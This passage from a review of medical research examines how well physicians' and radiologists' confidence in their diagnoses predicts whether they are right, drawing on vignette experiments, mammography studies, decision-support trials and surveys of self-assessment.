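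### How much surer are clinicians when they are right?

Later researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, which gives discrimination in percentage points.

The difference was small in a German study of rheumatology, which treats joint and autoimmune diseases. Gräf, Knitza and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, gave 33 physicians with experience in the field four vignettes each. The vignettes contained only the symptoms that real patients had entered into an app before seeing a specialist, with no results from examinations, blood tests or scans. The physicians could suggest up to three diagnoses. In half the cases, the referring doctor had suspected the wrong disease.

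The right diagnosis came first in 32% of the answers and was among the top three in 42%. The physicians put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the right diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it was not. Gräf and colleagues conclude that the physicians were mostly able to judge how likely they were to be right. That seems generous for a difference of six points, which may be partly due to chance with only 132 answers. Average confidence was about 58%, well above accuracy even if any answer with the right diagnosis in the top three counts as correct.

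Internal medicine residents did better in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. The 117 residents, from the Netherlands and the United States, diagnosed eight written cases, then saw each patient's history again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They were about 12 points more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 16). Right diagnoses took them 115 seconds on average and wrong ones 129, so a slower diagnosis was another weak sign of an error.

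The paper nevertheless describes the residents as poorly calibrated, because a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy (R² = 0.03, meaning that one accounted for 3% of the variation in the other). The 12-point difference is the relevant figure for a resident deciding which of their own eight diagnoses to check, since the R² compares residents with one another.

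Four or eight cases are too few to measure one person's discrimination well. For *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) therefore gave 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists 60 vignettes each, over five sessions. Each vignette described a patient with an acute headache, and the physician decided whether the patient needed investigation within 24 hours. This is a decision about urgency, not a full diagnosis, but it has a right answer under official guidelines. Half of the patients had at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck, a fever or a sudden onset. The physicians rated their confidence from 50%, for a random choice, to 100%.

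The physicians were right 78.6% of the time and 87.5% confident on average. The typical physician was only 4 points more confident when right than when wrong on a scale that covered 50 points, equivalent to about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.60, so the ratings reflected about 60% of the evidence behind the decisions. According to the headache study, this is typical of psychology experiments in which people judge what they have seen or heard, so the physicians were about as good as other people at telling when they were wrong.

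The physicians' confidence was the weakest guide to their accuracy where a mistake would be most dangerous. When they judged a case not urgent, their average confidence was 87.7% if they were right and 84.2% if they had missed a warning sign. That difference of 3.5 points is too small to use for deciding which patients to call back. They were less confident (81.7%) when they wrongly judged a case urgent, which is the safer mistake. Their confidence also did not vary with the number of warning signs, although vignettes with a single sign were much harder. On a typical single-sign vignette, 58% of the physicians were right, compared with about 87% when there were no signs or several.

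### Mistakes that feel like knowledge

All these averages combine different kinds of error, and physicians feel much less doubt when making some kinds than others. The clearest evidence comes from the 2023 survey on medical statistics by Lakhlifi and colleagues. On its true-or-false claims, clinicians and students had a median confidence of 88 in their right answers and 67 in their wrong ones. But the survey also included a calculation that doctors have to make, at least roughly, whenever they interpret a test.

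The question concerned a rapid Covid test that detects 90% of infected people and correctly clears 99% of healthy ones. Participants had to give the probability that someone with a positive result is infected. This depends heavily on how common the infection is. If 40 people in 10,000 have it, the test detects 36 of them but also wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,960 healthy people. Only 36 of about 136 positive results are then correct, so the right answer was about 26%.

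Of the 681 people who tried the calculation, 15% came within five percentage points of the correct answer. Another 38% answered close to 90%, which is the share of infected people the test detects, evidently mistaking it for the probability they had been asked for. Another 11% answered about 99%, the share of uninfected people who test negative.

Average confidence was 86 for correct answers and 71 for wrong answers that came from neither confusion, so lower confidence was some indication of those errors. But the two confusions produced 58% of all wrong answers. People who gave the 90% answer had an average confidence of 84. Those who gave the 99% answer averaged 93, which was higher than the average for correct answers. People who mistook one familiar quantity for another evidently felt that they knew the answer.

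The residents' study hints at the same thing in diagnosis. To mislead the residents, it first showed them patients who resembled the later cases but had a different disease. When residents wrongly diagnosed the earlier disease, their average confidence was 54%, compared with 47% for other errors and 63% for correct diagnoses. These errors also took no longer than correct diagnoses. However, the attempt to mislead failed overall, only 28 residents made such an error, and the differences in confidence did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

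If this pattern holds, doctors' confidence will tend to be useful for identifying the errors they make when they don't know what the diagnosis is, but not the errors they make when a wrong diagnosis fits the case well.

### Who wants help?

The residents also said, for each case, whether they would have liked to consult additional resources. They wanted to in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong (63% overall), but the difference was not statistically significant.

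Those three percentages imply that about 56% of the diagnoses were correct. In 100 cases, the residents would want help with 33 of the 56 correct diagnoses and 30 of the 44 wrong ones, or 63 in all. They would want no help with the other 37, including 14 wrong diagnoses. A random selection of 63 cases would include about 28 errors, so the residents would want help with only about two more errors than expected by chance.

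Even that small advantage may come mostly from how hard the cases were, not from the residents' insight. Residents make more errors on hard cases, and presumably they also want to look things up more often. When the researchers adjusted for differences between cases and between residents, the odds of wanting help after a correct diagnosis were 0.82 times the odds after a wrong one. The reported standard error implies a plausible range of about 0.57 to 1.16, which is consistent with a useful difference or with none.

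Wanting help with a correct diagnosis is not poor judgement in itself. Suppose that asking costs *c* in time and trouble, that help corrects a share *f* of the errors it reaches, and that each correction is worth *b*. For a well-calibrated doctor, asking is worthwhile whenever

(1 − confidence) × *f* × *b* > *c*

If help corrects half of the errors physicians ask about, and a correction is worth 20 times the trouble of asking, a physician should ask whenever she is less than 90% sure. The residents' average confidence was a little over 60% when they were right and around 50% when they were wrong, so by this rule they should have wanted help with nearly every case. Their 33 unnecessary requests are therefore easy to defend, but their decisions not to look anything up for 14 wrong diagnoses, a third of all their wrong diagnoses, are not.

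The table compares the wish for help in the three studies that recorded it for right and wrong answers.

| Clinicians and task | Wanted help when right (%) | Wanted help when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty internists, hard cases (Friedman) | 46 | 74 |
| Residents, hard cases (Friedman) | 50 | 73 |
| Residents, eight written cases | 59 | 68 |
| Clinicians and students, test calculation | 72 | 79 |

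Friedman's participants were best at telling which of their diagnoses were wrong, possibly because a four-point rating records degrees of doubt that a yes-or-no question misses. In the test calculation, 75% of the people who had confused two quantities would have sought help in real life, barely more than the 72% among people who were right. Among people who gave other wrong answers, 84% would have done so.

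These figures describe what people said they wanted when asking had no downside. In practice, doctors seem to ask for help far less often. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) cites a trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program that doctors had to open themselves. Junior doctors in children's outpatient care looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. Some of them may have asked a senior colleague instead, and many of their cases were probably straightforward. Still, the gap between 2% and the roughly 60% in the experiments is a reason not to assume that busy doctors will ask for help as often as they say they want it. Even on written cases, Meyer's internists requested fewer tests the more confident they were.

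### Help on request and help that arrives unasked

Based on his results, Friedman distinguished between software that gives doctors advice only when they ask, often called "pull", and software that offers it unasked, often called "push". Pull interrupts doctors less, but it works only if they know when they need help. Friedman called waiting for doctors to ask "suboptimal", though he did not want software to give advice all the time either. Unneeded advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and doctors who wrongly believe they are right may ignore advice they did not ask for.

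Based on the faculty figures, physicians who got help only when they asked for it would get it for 37 of their 50 wrong diagnoses in 100 cases as hard as Friedman's. Giving help in every case would cover the other 13, but it would also interrupt 27 confident and correct diagnoses.

Doctors who get advice on a wrong diagnosis do not always correct it. Friedman (1999) tested two diagnostic programs, apparently with the same group of participants. The participants listed the right disease in 39.5% of cases before consulting a program and 45.4% afterwards. Kostopoulou and colleagues give the figures without the students as 46.4% and 50.8%, a net correction of about one error in twelve. At that rate, giving the faculty advice in all 100 cases would require 40 extra consultations and add about one correct diagnosis. The gain could be even smaller, because the extra errors are the ones the doctors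 felt sure about.

*A randomized trial of the effectiveness of on-demand versus computer-triggered drug decision* (2008) compared the two approaches, though for prescribing rather than diagnosis. In the trial, 28 primary care physicians used software that checked prescriptions for problems such as wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. Half of them saw warnings only if they asked for a review. The others saw warnings automatically, but could choose how severe a problem had to be before one appeared.

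| | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing problems the software found | 4,445 | 6,505 |
| Problems the physician saw | 41 (0.9%) | 668 (10.3%) |
| Prescriptions revised, of those seen | 31 (75.6%) | 81 (12.1%) |

Physicians who asked for a review usually acted on it, but they hardly ever asked. Physicians who got automatic warnings were alerted to many more problems but dismissed most of the warnings, usually because they already knew about the interaction, thought it unimportant or judged that the benefit outweighed the risk. Automatic warnings led to revisions for 1.2% of all the problems found, compared with 0.7% when physicians had to ask for a review. Six months later, the overall frequency of prescribing problems did not differ between the groups, although patients in the automatic group were less often taking two drugs that did the same job.

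Advice that doctors haven't asked for may help more if it arrives before they settle on a diagnosis. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested this with 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, ovarian cancer could be mistaken for irritable bowel syndrome, and a blood clot in the lung for a chest infection. The GPs read a short introduction, then asked about symptoms, examination findings and tests, and a researcher displayed the answers on their screens.

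One group worked without help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking their first question. A third group gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of the diseases their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

The GPs without help were right in 63% of cases, those with the early list in 69% and those with the late list in 65%. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list as without help (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). With the late list they were 1.10 times as high, but the confidence interval (0.88 to 1.37) included 1, so the late list may have had no effect. The early list did not make the GPs ask more questions or take longer.

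Kostopoulou and colleagues explain the result by noting that doctors think of a few diseases within seconds of meeting a patient, and that these determine which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. By the time a late list appears, a doctor may have skipped a question that would have pointed to a different disease, or explained away a finding that didn't fit. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family doctors may miss cancers they don't consider early on.

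The trial is stronger evidence that early advice helps than that it works better than late advice. It compared each kind of help with no help, and the two intervals overlap considerably. It also did not record how confident the GPs were, so the extra correct diagnoses may have come from doctors who were already in doubt. The early list was unusually favourable because it always contained the right disease, and the GPs had to keep it on the screen for at least 20 seconds and confirm that they had read it. Even with this list, they got 31% of the cases wrong.

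## Do radiologists know which images they have misread?

Radiologists are right more often when they feel sure of a reading than when they don't. It is less clear how much their confidence helps to identify missed cancers, the most dangerous mistake, because a radiologist who never notices a tumour has no reason to doubt that the image is normal.

### Finding the abnormality first

A physician diagnosing a vignette gets the findings in writing. She may misjudge what a fever and aching joints mean, but she knows the patient has them. A radiologist has to find an abnormality before she can interpret it, and many images contain none. She makes an error of detection if she overlooks an abnormality, and an error of interpretation if she notices it but misjudges what it is. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are errors of detection, in which the abnormality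 is visible in hindsight, and 20–40% are errors of interpretation.

Lack of medical knowledge is not the main cause of missed lung disease, as *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* points out. So a radiologist who knew more about lung cancer would not necessarily doubt a film on which she had noticed nothing abnormal.

A radiologist can be well calibrated without knowing which films she has misread. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* puts the error rate at about 33% on films that contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice, where most films are normal. A radiologist who reads 100 films, 12 of them abnormal, would match both figures if she missed four of the 12 and made no other mistakes. She would call 92 films normal and be right about 88 of them, or 96%. If she were 96% sure of every normal reading,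 her confidence would match her accuracy, but it wouldn't help her find the four she missed because it would be the same for all 92 films.

But some misses may leave the radiologist with a little doubt. Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for small lumps called nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that in about 30% of the misses, the radiologist's gaze never settled near the nodule. In about 25%, it rested there for less than 0.6 seconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist hadn't recognised anything. In the other 45%, it stayed longer, so they assumed that the radiologist had noticed the nodule and dismissed it.

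If readers can feel doubt only about the nodules they dismissed, their confidence could help identify at most somewhat under half of these misses. The proportions vary, though. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* says the three types are traditionally considered roughly equally common, and *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* cites a study in which readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. The latter paper also cautions that a single time limit only crudely separates nodules the reader failed to recognise from those she considered and rejected, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

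Eye tracking also casts some doubt on the figure of 60–80% for errors of detection. If a radiologist studies a nodule, decides it is a blood vessel and leaves it out of the report, a colleague who later reviews the report will probably assume that the radiologist never saw it. Some apparent errors of detection may therefore be errors of interpretation.

An image can also contain more than one abnormality, and radiologists who have found one sometimes overlook another. A radiologist who spots a fracture but misses a nodule on the same film may be justifiably very confident about the fracture, but a single confidence rating for the whole film can't show that this confidence applies only to the fracture.

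### 119 radiologists and 109 mammograms each

The largest body of evidence on radiologists' confidence comes from a study of mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The researchers invited 469 American radiologists, and 119 completed the study. Among those who completed it, 64% had read mammograms for more than ten years, and 72% read at least 50 a week.

The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to read one of four test sets. Every set contained 109 screening examinations with earlier images for comparison. Two sets included 15 women with cancer and the other two included 30. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months of the mammogram, and as cancer-free if two years passed without a diagnosis. The radiologists knew that cancer was more common in the test than in ordinary screening, but not how common.

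For each examination, they marked the most significant finding, if any, and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. They then rated their confidence in that decision on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident", with "neutral" in the middle. Three expert radiologists judged that two of the 15 cancers in the first two sets and nine of the 30 in the others were so hard to find that fewer than a quarter of their colleagues would notice them.

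In *Is confidence of mammographic assessment a good predictor of accuracy?*, Geller and colleagues (2012) used the ratings to examine how far a radiologist's decision could be trusted. They calculated the positive predictive value (the share of recalled women who had cancer) and the negative predictive value (the share of non-recalled women who did not).

Among radiologists who read fewer than 100 mammograms a week, the share of recalled women who had cancer (the positive predictive value) was 2.93 times as high when the radiologists were very confident as when they were neutral (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 4.27). Since this share can't exceed 100%, at most about a third of the women they recalled with neutral confidence can have had cancer.

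The results for women the radiologists did not recall were less consistent. Among low-volume readers, the negative predictive value rose with confidence. Among high-volume readers, it rose with confidence when Geller and colleagues compared the decisions with those of the expert panel (p = 0.02), but there was no clear trend when they compared them with who actually had cancer (p = 0.32). So when high-volume readers were more confident in not recalling a woman, the experts were more likely to agree, but the woman was not clearly less likely to have cancer. Radiologists can hardly be expected to doubt their decision about a cancer that the experts would also have missed.

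The negative predictive value also has little room to improve. Of the 109 women, 15 had cancer and 94 were healthy, so a radiologist who recalled nobody would have a value of 86%. A modest benefit of confidence would therefore be hard to detect.

The radiologists also rated their general ability. Yee (2012), in *Confidence boosts mammography interpretation accuracy*, reports that those who called themselves above average had a positive predictive value 1.06 times that of the self-described average readers, and the self-described experts 1.08 times. Confidence in a particular examination was much more informative than this, at least for the low-volume readers. Radiologists are also poor at estimating their own false-positive rates, according to AuntMinnie's *Are rads overconfident in their mammography skills?*

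### Did confidence bring more false alarms?

Carney, Bogart and colleagues (2012) analysed the same readings differently in *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy of Screening Mammography*. They separated the women with cancer from those without it and measured how often the radiologists recalled each group at each level of confidence. They excluded 1,443 readings that took more than five minutes and 39 with timing errors, which left 11,484 readings.

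When a woman had cancer, radiologists who were very confident were 1.32 times as likely to recall her as those who were neutral (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.50), after adjustment for lesion type, breast density and the radiologist's experience. The table gives the unadjusted figures, which are available for women with and without cancer. The last column divides the first ratio by the second to measure how strongly a recall pointed to cancer compared with one made with neutral confidence.

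| Confidence | Recall of women with cancer | Recall of women without cancer | Strength of a recall as a sign of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 1.30 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| Confident | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.7 |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not confident | 0.93 | 1.41 | 0.7 |

Very confident radiologists recalled more of the women with cancer and only about half as many of the healthy women. This fits the higher predictive values that Geller's team found.

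The paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that higher confidence went with *more* false positives. This conclusion seems to come from a separate result about viewing time. The longer radiologists looked at a healthy woman's mammogram, the more likely they were to recall her. Each extra minute raised the risk of such a false positive by 42% in very confident readings and 20% in readings made without confidence. When a radiologist looks for a long time and ends up certain, it may often be because they have found something and decided that it matters. But this doesn't imply that confident readings produced more false positives overall, and the table shows that they produced fewer.

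The seemingly reassuring figures for women with cancer don't show that a confident all-clear is safe, because obvious cancers probably account for many of the confident recalls. A radiologist deciding which all-clears to recheck doesn't know which women have cancer, so the negative predictive value is more useful to her. The results on that measure were mixed.

### Sure of the cancer, or sure of the recall?

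A radiologist who recalls half of all women will find more cancers than one who recalls a tenth, even if she reads mammograms no better, but she will also recall more women without cancer. In the test sets, more confident radiologists recalled more of the women with cancer and fewer of those without it, so their confidence ratings carried information about cancer and did not just reflect readiness to recall.

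Readiness to recall may still have affected them. The radiologists rated their confidence in the decision, not in the presence of cancer. A radiologist may be certain that a woman's lump needs an ultrasound scan while thinking it is probably a harmless cyst. If she turns out to be healthy, the recall counts as a confident false positive, although most experts would have recalled her too. According to Yee, radiologists were more confident about examinations that the expert panel wanted recalled, whether or not the woman had cancer.

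Radiologists who were not confident also recalled healthy women 41% more often than those who were neutral, presumably to be on the safe side. This makes sense when a missed cancer does so much more harm than an unnecessary scan, just as it made sense for the residents in the earlier experiments to want help with diagnoses that were probably right. A low confidence rating may therefore reflect caution as much as poor judgment.

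Both papers also pooled readings from many radiologists. The better radiologists may have chosen "very confident" more often. If so, some of the difference between confident and neutral readings would reflect differences in skill between radiologists, rather than how well each radiologist can identify her own mistakes.

Some studies use "confidence" to mean something other than certainty about a diagnosis. In *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers*, a study of Australian breast radiologists, a rating of 1 meant complete confidence that the case was normal and 5 meant complete confidence that it was malignant. Ratings at both ends of this scale indicate certainty and those in the middle indicate doubt, so a radiologist who gives many fives is more suspicious of cancer than her colleagues but no more certain of her diagnoses.

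### Tumours that someone has already found

Errors of interpretation are easier to isolate, because researchers can show radiologists a known tumour and ask only what it is. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors* (Lawrenz, Cui and colleagues, 2025), two specialists in muscle and bone imaging at Vanderbilt University Medical Center each classified 50 tumours as benign or malignant from MRI scans. All were either myxomas, which are harmless, or myxofibrosarcomas, which are cancers and can look very similar. The researchers checked the specialists' answers against the pathologist's diagnosis after surgery.

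The radiologists described each diagnosis as "equivocal", "probably" or "consistent with", in rising order of confidence. They were right in 25 of the 26 readings (96%) where they chose "consistent with", and in 49 of the other 74 (66%).

The radiologists' confident diagnoses were right more often than those of Friedman's faculty internists, mainly because the radiologists were more accurate overall (74% against 50%). In both studies, confident diagnoses were right 30 percentage points more often than unsure ones. Tau-b, the correlation calculated earlier for the internists, was also almost the same, at 0.30 for the radiologists and 0.29 for the faculty.

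Still, a colleague who checked the 74 uncertain readings would have seen 25 of the 26 wrong ones, compared with about 19 in a random selection of 74. However, the colleague would have had to check three-quarters of all the readings.

Low confidence may also have revealed mistakes that comparing the two radiologists' readings would have missed. The radiologists disagreed on 14 tumours, so one of them was wrong each time, which accounts for 14 of the 26 errors. The other 12 must come from six tumours that both misclassified. Only one wrong reading in the whole study was confident, so both radiologists were unsure about at least five of those six.

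With so few readings, the true accuracy of the confident ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Two radiologists from one hospital also can't represent the whole profession.

The radiologists then saw additional images, taken after an injection of contrast dye, for the 42 patients who had them. They now chose "consistent with" in 39% of readings, up from 26%, but were right in 73%, almost the same as before. Their confident readings were 91% accurate (30 of 33) and the others 61% (31 of 51). More information seems to have increased confidence without improving accuracy, as in Oskamp's experiment with a patient's case history, although the before-and-after comparison is not exact because the second set of readings covered eight fewer patients.

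#### Cancers that look harmless

*AI calls the bluff* (Mendes, Mota and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results. One experienced breast radiologist classified 114 mammogram images, which showed either triple-negative cancers or lesions that a biopsy had proved benign. Triple-negative cancer is an aggressive type that lacks the three features most targeted drugs act on. On a mammogram, it often appears as a smooth, round mass that resembles a harmless lump.

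The radiologist got 74 images right (65%) and rated confidence in each answer from 1 (low) to 4 (full). Confidence averaged about 3.4 for right answers and 3.1 for wrong ones, so it seems to have been slightly informative, although separating the answers gives a different result.

| Radiologist's answer | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3.59 (37 images) | 2.92 (25 images) |
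| Benign | 3.14 (37 images) | 3.27 (15 images) |

The radiologist was clearly less confident in false alarms than in correct diagnoses of cancer. But among the lesions the radiologist called benign, confidence was slightly higher for the 15 missed cancers than for the lesions that really were benign. That small difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that rechecking the least confident "benign" diagnoses would have helped find the missed cancers.

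Mendes and colleagues interpret the high confidence as a sign of systematic misperception. In other words, a radiologist has no more reason to doubt her reading when a cancer looks exactly like a harmless lump than when she never notices the cancer. The physicians in the headache experiment had a similar problem with the warning signs they missed.

Radiologists may not be equally confident about all the cancers they miss. Mendes and colleagues chose a type of cancer known for looking benign, and they tested only one person. The soft-tissue tumours were also hard to tell apart, yet the two radiologists at Vanderbilt were rarely confident when they were wrong. Perhaps they doubted themselves because they knew that the two diseases look alike. In that case, their confidence would depend as much on what they had learned about these tumours as on any sense that a particular reading was wrong.

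### Chest X-rays and physicians of different training

Many physicians who read X-rays are not radiologists. For *Family medicine residents' skill levels in emergency chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Al Shammari, Hassan and colleagues sent an online test to 600 physicians in Saudi Arabia, and 205 completed it: 89 medical interns, 74 family medicine residents, 21 general practitioners and 21 radiology residents. Each physician saw ten chest X-rays with a short description of the patient, chose the most likely diagnosis from a list and rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which the paper reports as a percentage.

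Physicians with higher average confidence tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation compares physicians with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them knew which of their ten answers were wrong.

Some of the correlation comes from the radiology residents, who had a mean confidence of 87.9% and got 90.5% of the cases right. The other three groups had a mean confidence of 64–67% and got 58–62% right. But training doesn't explain all of the correlation, because more confident physicians were still more likely to be among the top scorers after the researchers adjusted for training.

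The results for individual X-rays are more useful for judging whether physicians know which images they have misread. The table lists the six X-rays for which the paper gives the number of physicians, out of 205, who were right.

| X-ray | Mean confidence (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 pneumonia | 70.0 | 85.4 |
| Free air in the abdomen | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| Normal | 63.1 | about 80 |
| Collapsed upper part of the left lung | 61.5 | 45.4 |
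| Pneumonia in the lower part of the left lung | 63.6 | 43.4 |
| Air in the centre of the chest | 58.6 | 42.0 |

Accuracy was 43 points lower for the case with air in the centre of the chest than for the Covid-19 case, while confidence was 11 points lower. The drop in confidence was about a quarter of the drop in accuracy, as it was among the physiotherapists and dentists in the experiments on difficulty.

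Physicians were about equally confident on the normal X-ray and the one with pneumonia, but roughly 80% read the normal one correctly and only 43% recognised the pneumonia. The pneumonia was faint on the front view but obvious on the side view, which physicians often ignore, according to Al Shammari and colleagues. Those who didn't look at the side view may have seen nothing abnormal and felt about as confident as they did on the normal X-ray. The averages can't prove this, since some of the physicians who got the pneumonia wrong may have noticed an abnormality but misidentified it.

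On the normal X-ray, by contrast, physicians were considerably less confident than their accuracy justified. This may be because calling an image normal requires being sure that they have missed nothing, which is harder than identifying a visible abnormality such as free air.

### What "possibly" and "likely" turn out to mean

In daily work, radiologists express confidence in words. A report might say "possible pneumonia" or "likely pneumonia", and the physician who reads it decides whether to order another test. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked how well these words matched the facts in 2,662 pairs of 2023 reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Each pair had a chest X-ray report and a matching CT report. The researchers used the CT report as the reference standard because a CT scan is far more detailed than an X-ray.

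The researchers converted phrases such as "likely" into numbers using a survey in which radiologists had said what probability each phrase conveyed. People don't agree on an exact figure, so the researchers represented each phrase by a range of probabilities, with some values more typical than others. They then compared these probabilities with how often the CT report confirmed the condition.

In general, radiologists were underconfident when they used words such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used words such as "likely". They tended to be underconfident about common conditions such as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. The pattern also differed between individuals, with some preferring "may" and others often writing "likely". The team worked out which word substitutions would improve calibration. MIT News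 quotes Wang's example that radiologists might be better calibrated if they wrote that pneumonia was "likely present" instead of "present".

These errors are less alarming than they sound. Anyone who judges probability imperfectly will find that some things they call unlikely happen more often than they expected, and some things they call likely happen less often. A radiologist's wording can still be informative if conditions described as "likely" turn up more often than those described as "possible".

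Patient selection may also have exaggerated the underconfidence. The study included only patients who had both scans, and doctors are more likely to order a CT scan when they remain worried. A "possible" pneumonia in a patient who goes on to have a CT may therefore be more probable than one in a patient who is sent home. The reference standard is also imperfect, because radiologists wrote the CT reports too, and a language model extracted the diagnoses from both sets of reports, with slightly lower accuracy on the CT reports. Because the meaning of each phrase came from a survey, a radiologist who uses "likely" to mean a lower probability than her colleagues do would appear overconfident.

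There seems to be little other recent work on radiologists' calibration. A 2026 benchmark for AI models, RadLE 2.0, included a panel of radiologists for comparison. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the scoring rewarded confident right answers, deducted as much for confident wrong ones and gave zero for "I don't know". The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on 200 cases. That total doesn't show how well the radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. A panel that was right in 150 cases, wrong in 50 and fully confident in all of them would score 1,000, as would one that was right and fully confident in 100 cases and answered "I don't know" to the rest.

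Meta-d′ would be a better measure because it allows for how hard the images were, but a PubMed search found no papers since 2023 that report it for radiologists. The search may have missed work that uses other terms. The mammography test sets would suit the method fairly well, since each radiologist made 109 yes-or-no decisions and rated their confidence in each, and Rahnev found most measures reasonably reliable at 100 trials. But each set had only 15 or 30 cancers, so the estimate for any one radiologist would still be rough.

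## Do more experienced or more skilled clinicians judge themselves better?

Clinicians usually become more confident with experience, but they don't reliably become more accurate or better at estimating their overall ability. Experience may help more with judging whether a particular diagnosis is right. In two recent studies of skin disease, experienced dermatologists' confidence distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones better than beginners' did.

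Years of practice are a poor measure of skill. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* found that years of experience made no difference to accuracy among 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. In *Survey of practitioners' competency for diagnosis of acute diseases*, general practitioners who had graduated from medical school longer ago tended to score lower on ten chest X-ray cases (correlation of −0.44).

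Judging one's performance in general is also different from judging one case. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, report that researchers disagree about which matters more. Some worry most about physicians who overrate their skills. Eva and Regehr argue that physicians rarely need to rate their overall ability and that it is more important to notice when a case calls for slowing down. Eva and Regehr also found that people who could skip test questions tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong.

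### Doctors' estimates of their own performance

*Accuracy of physician self-assessment compared with observed measures of competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed studies that compared physicians' global self-assessments with outside measures. Of 725 articles, 17 met the review's criteria, and these contained 20 comparisons. Thirteen comparisons showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive relationship. In several of the studies, the least skilled physicians and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

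The 17 studies covered many kinds of competence and varied in quality, and counting positive and negative results doesn't show how strong the relationship is. Among later reviewers, Jaspan, Wysocka and colleagues (2022) call the correlation weak in *Improving the Relationship Between Confidence and Competence*, while Fraundorf and colleagues call it weak to moderate.

Mammography allows a more exact comparison, because American breast imaging facilities have to collect and review the outcomes of their examinations. Fenton and colleagues (2006), in *Reality check*, asked 105 radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire how often they recommended various next steps after a screening mammogram, and how often the biopsies they recommended showed cancer. The researchers then calculated the true figures from 336,128 mammograms that the same radiologists had read.

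| | Radiologists' average estimate (%) | True average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms leading to immediate extra imaging | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Mammograms leading to an early repeat examination | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Mammograms leading directly to biopsy or surgical evaluation | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Biopsy recommendations that found cancer | 18.3 | 27.6 |

Berner and Graber (2008), in *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, argue that physicians in general underestimate how likely they are to be wrong. These radiologists made the opposite mistake about their biopsy recommendations, thinking that fewer than one in five found cancer when more than one in four did.

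This may have explanations other than modesty. A radiologist who directly recommends a biopsy after 0.6% of screening mammograms can underestimate that rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, but can overestimate it by much more. She may also remember the few women she sent for biopsy far better than the hundreds she didn't. Because the figures are averages, they don't show whether the radiologists who recalled the most women knew that they did.

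Andrea Cook and colleagues later surveyed 174 radiologists in six American mammography registries and counted how many accurately estimated their own performance rates. According to AuntMinnie, 78% were accurate about their recall rate and 74% about their cancer detection rate, but only 26% about the share of their biopsy recommendations that found cancer and 19% about their false-positive rate.

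The contrast between 78% and 19% is odd, because the recall rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal in screening, so a radiologist who knows her recall rate also roughly knows her false-positive rate. Suppose she reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, five of whom have cancer, and recalls 91, including all five with cancer. Her recall rate is 9.1%. The other 86 recalls are false alarms, so her false-positive rate is 86 out of 995 healthy women, or 8.6%.

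Many of the radiologists therefore probably misunderstood the term. Anyone who took "false-positive rate" to mean the share of recalled women who turn out to be healthy would have answered about 95% in this example. The clinicians who misread the Covid test in the earlier statistics survey made a similar mistake. Such confusion shows a gap in a radiologist's knowledge of statistics more than in her self-awareness.

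Cook's team found little evidence that experience, fellowship training or audit reports improved the radiologists' estimates, although it had expected all three to help. Almost all the radiologists (96%) said they received audit reports. Radiologists who read 1,000 mammograms a year or fewer estimated their recall rate less accurately. Radiologists who often used numbers when talking to patients estimated their cancer detection rate more accurately.

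The survey's comparisons with colleagues only weakly support the news report's claim that radiologists think they are better than they are. On cancer detection, 72% of the radiologists rated themselves equal to their peers and 23% rated themselves higher, which leaves about 5% who rated themselves lower. More radiologists placed themselves above their peers than below, but most did not claim to be better than average.

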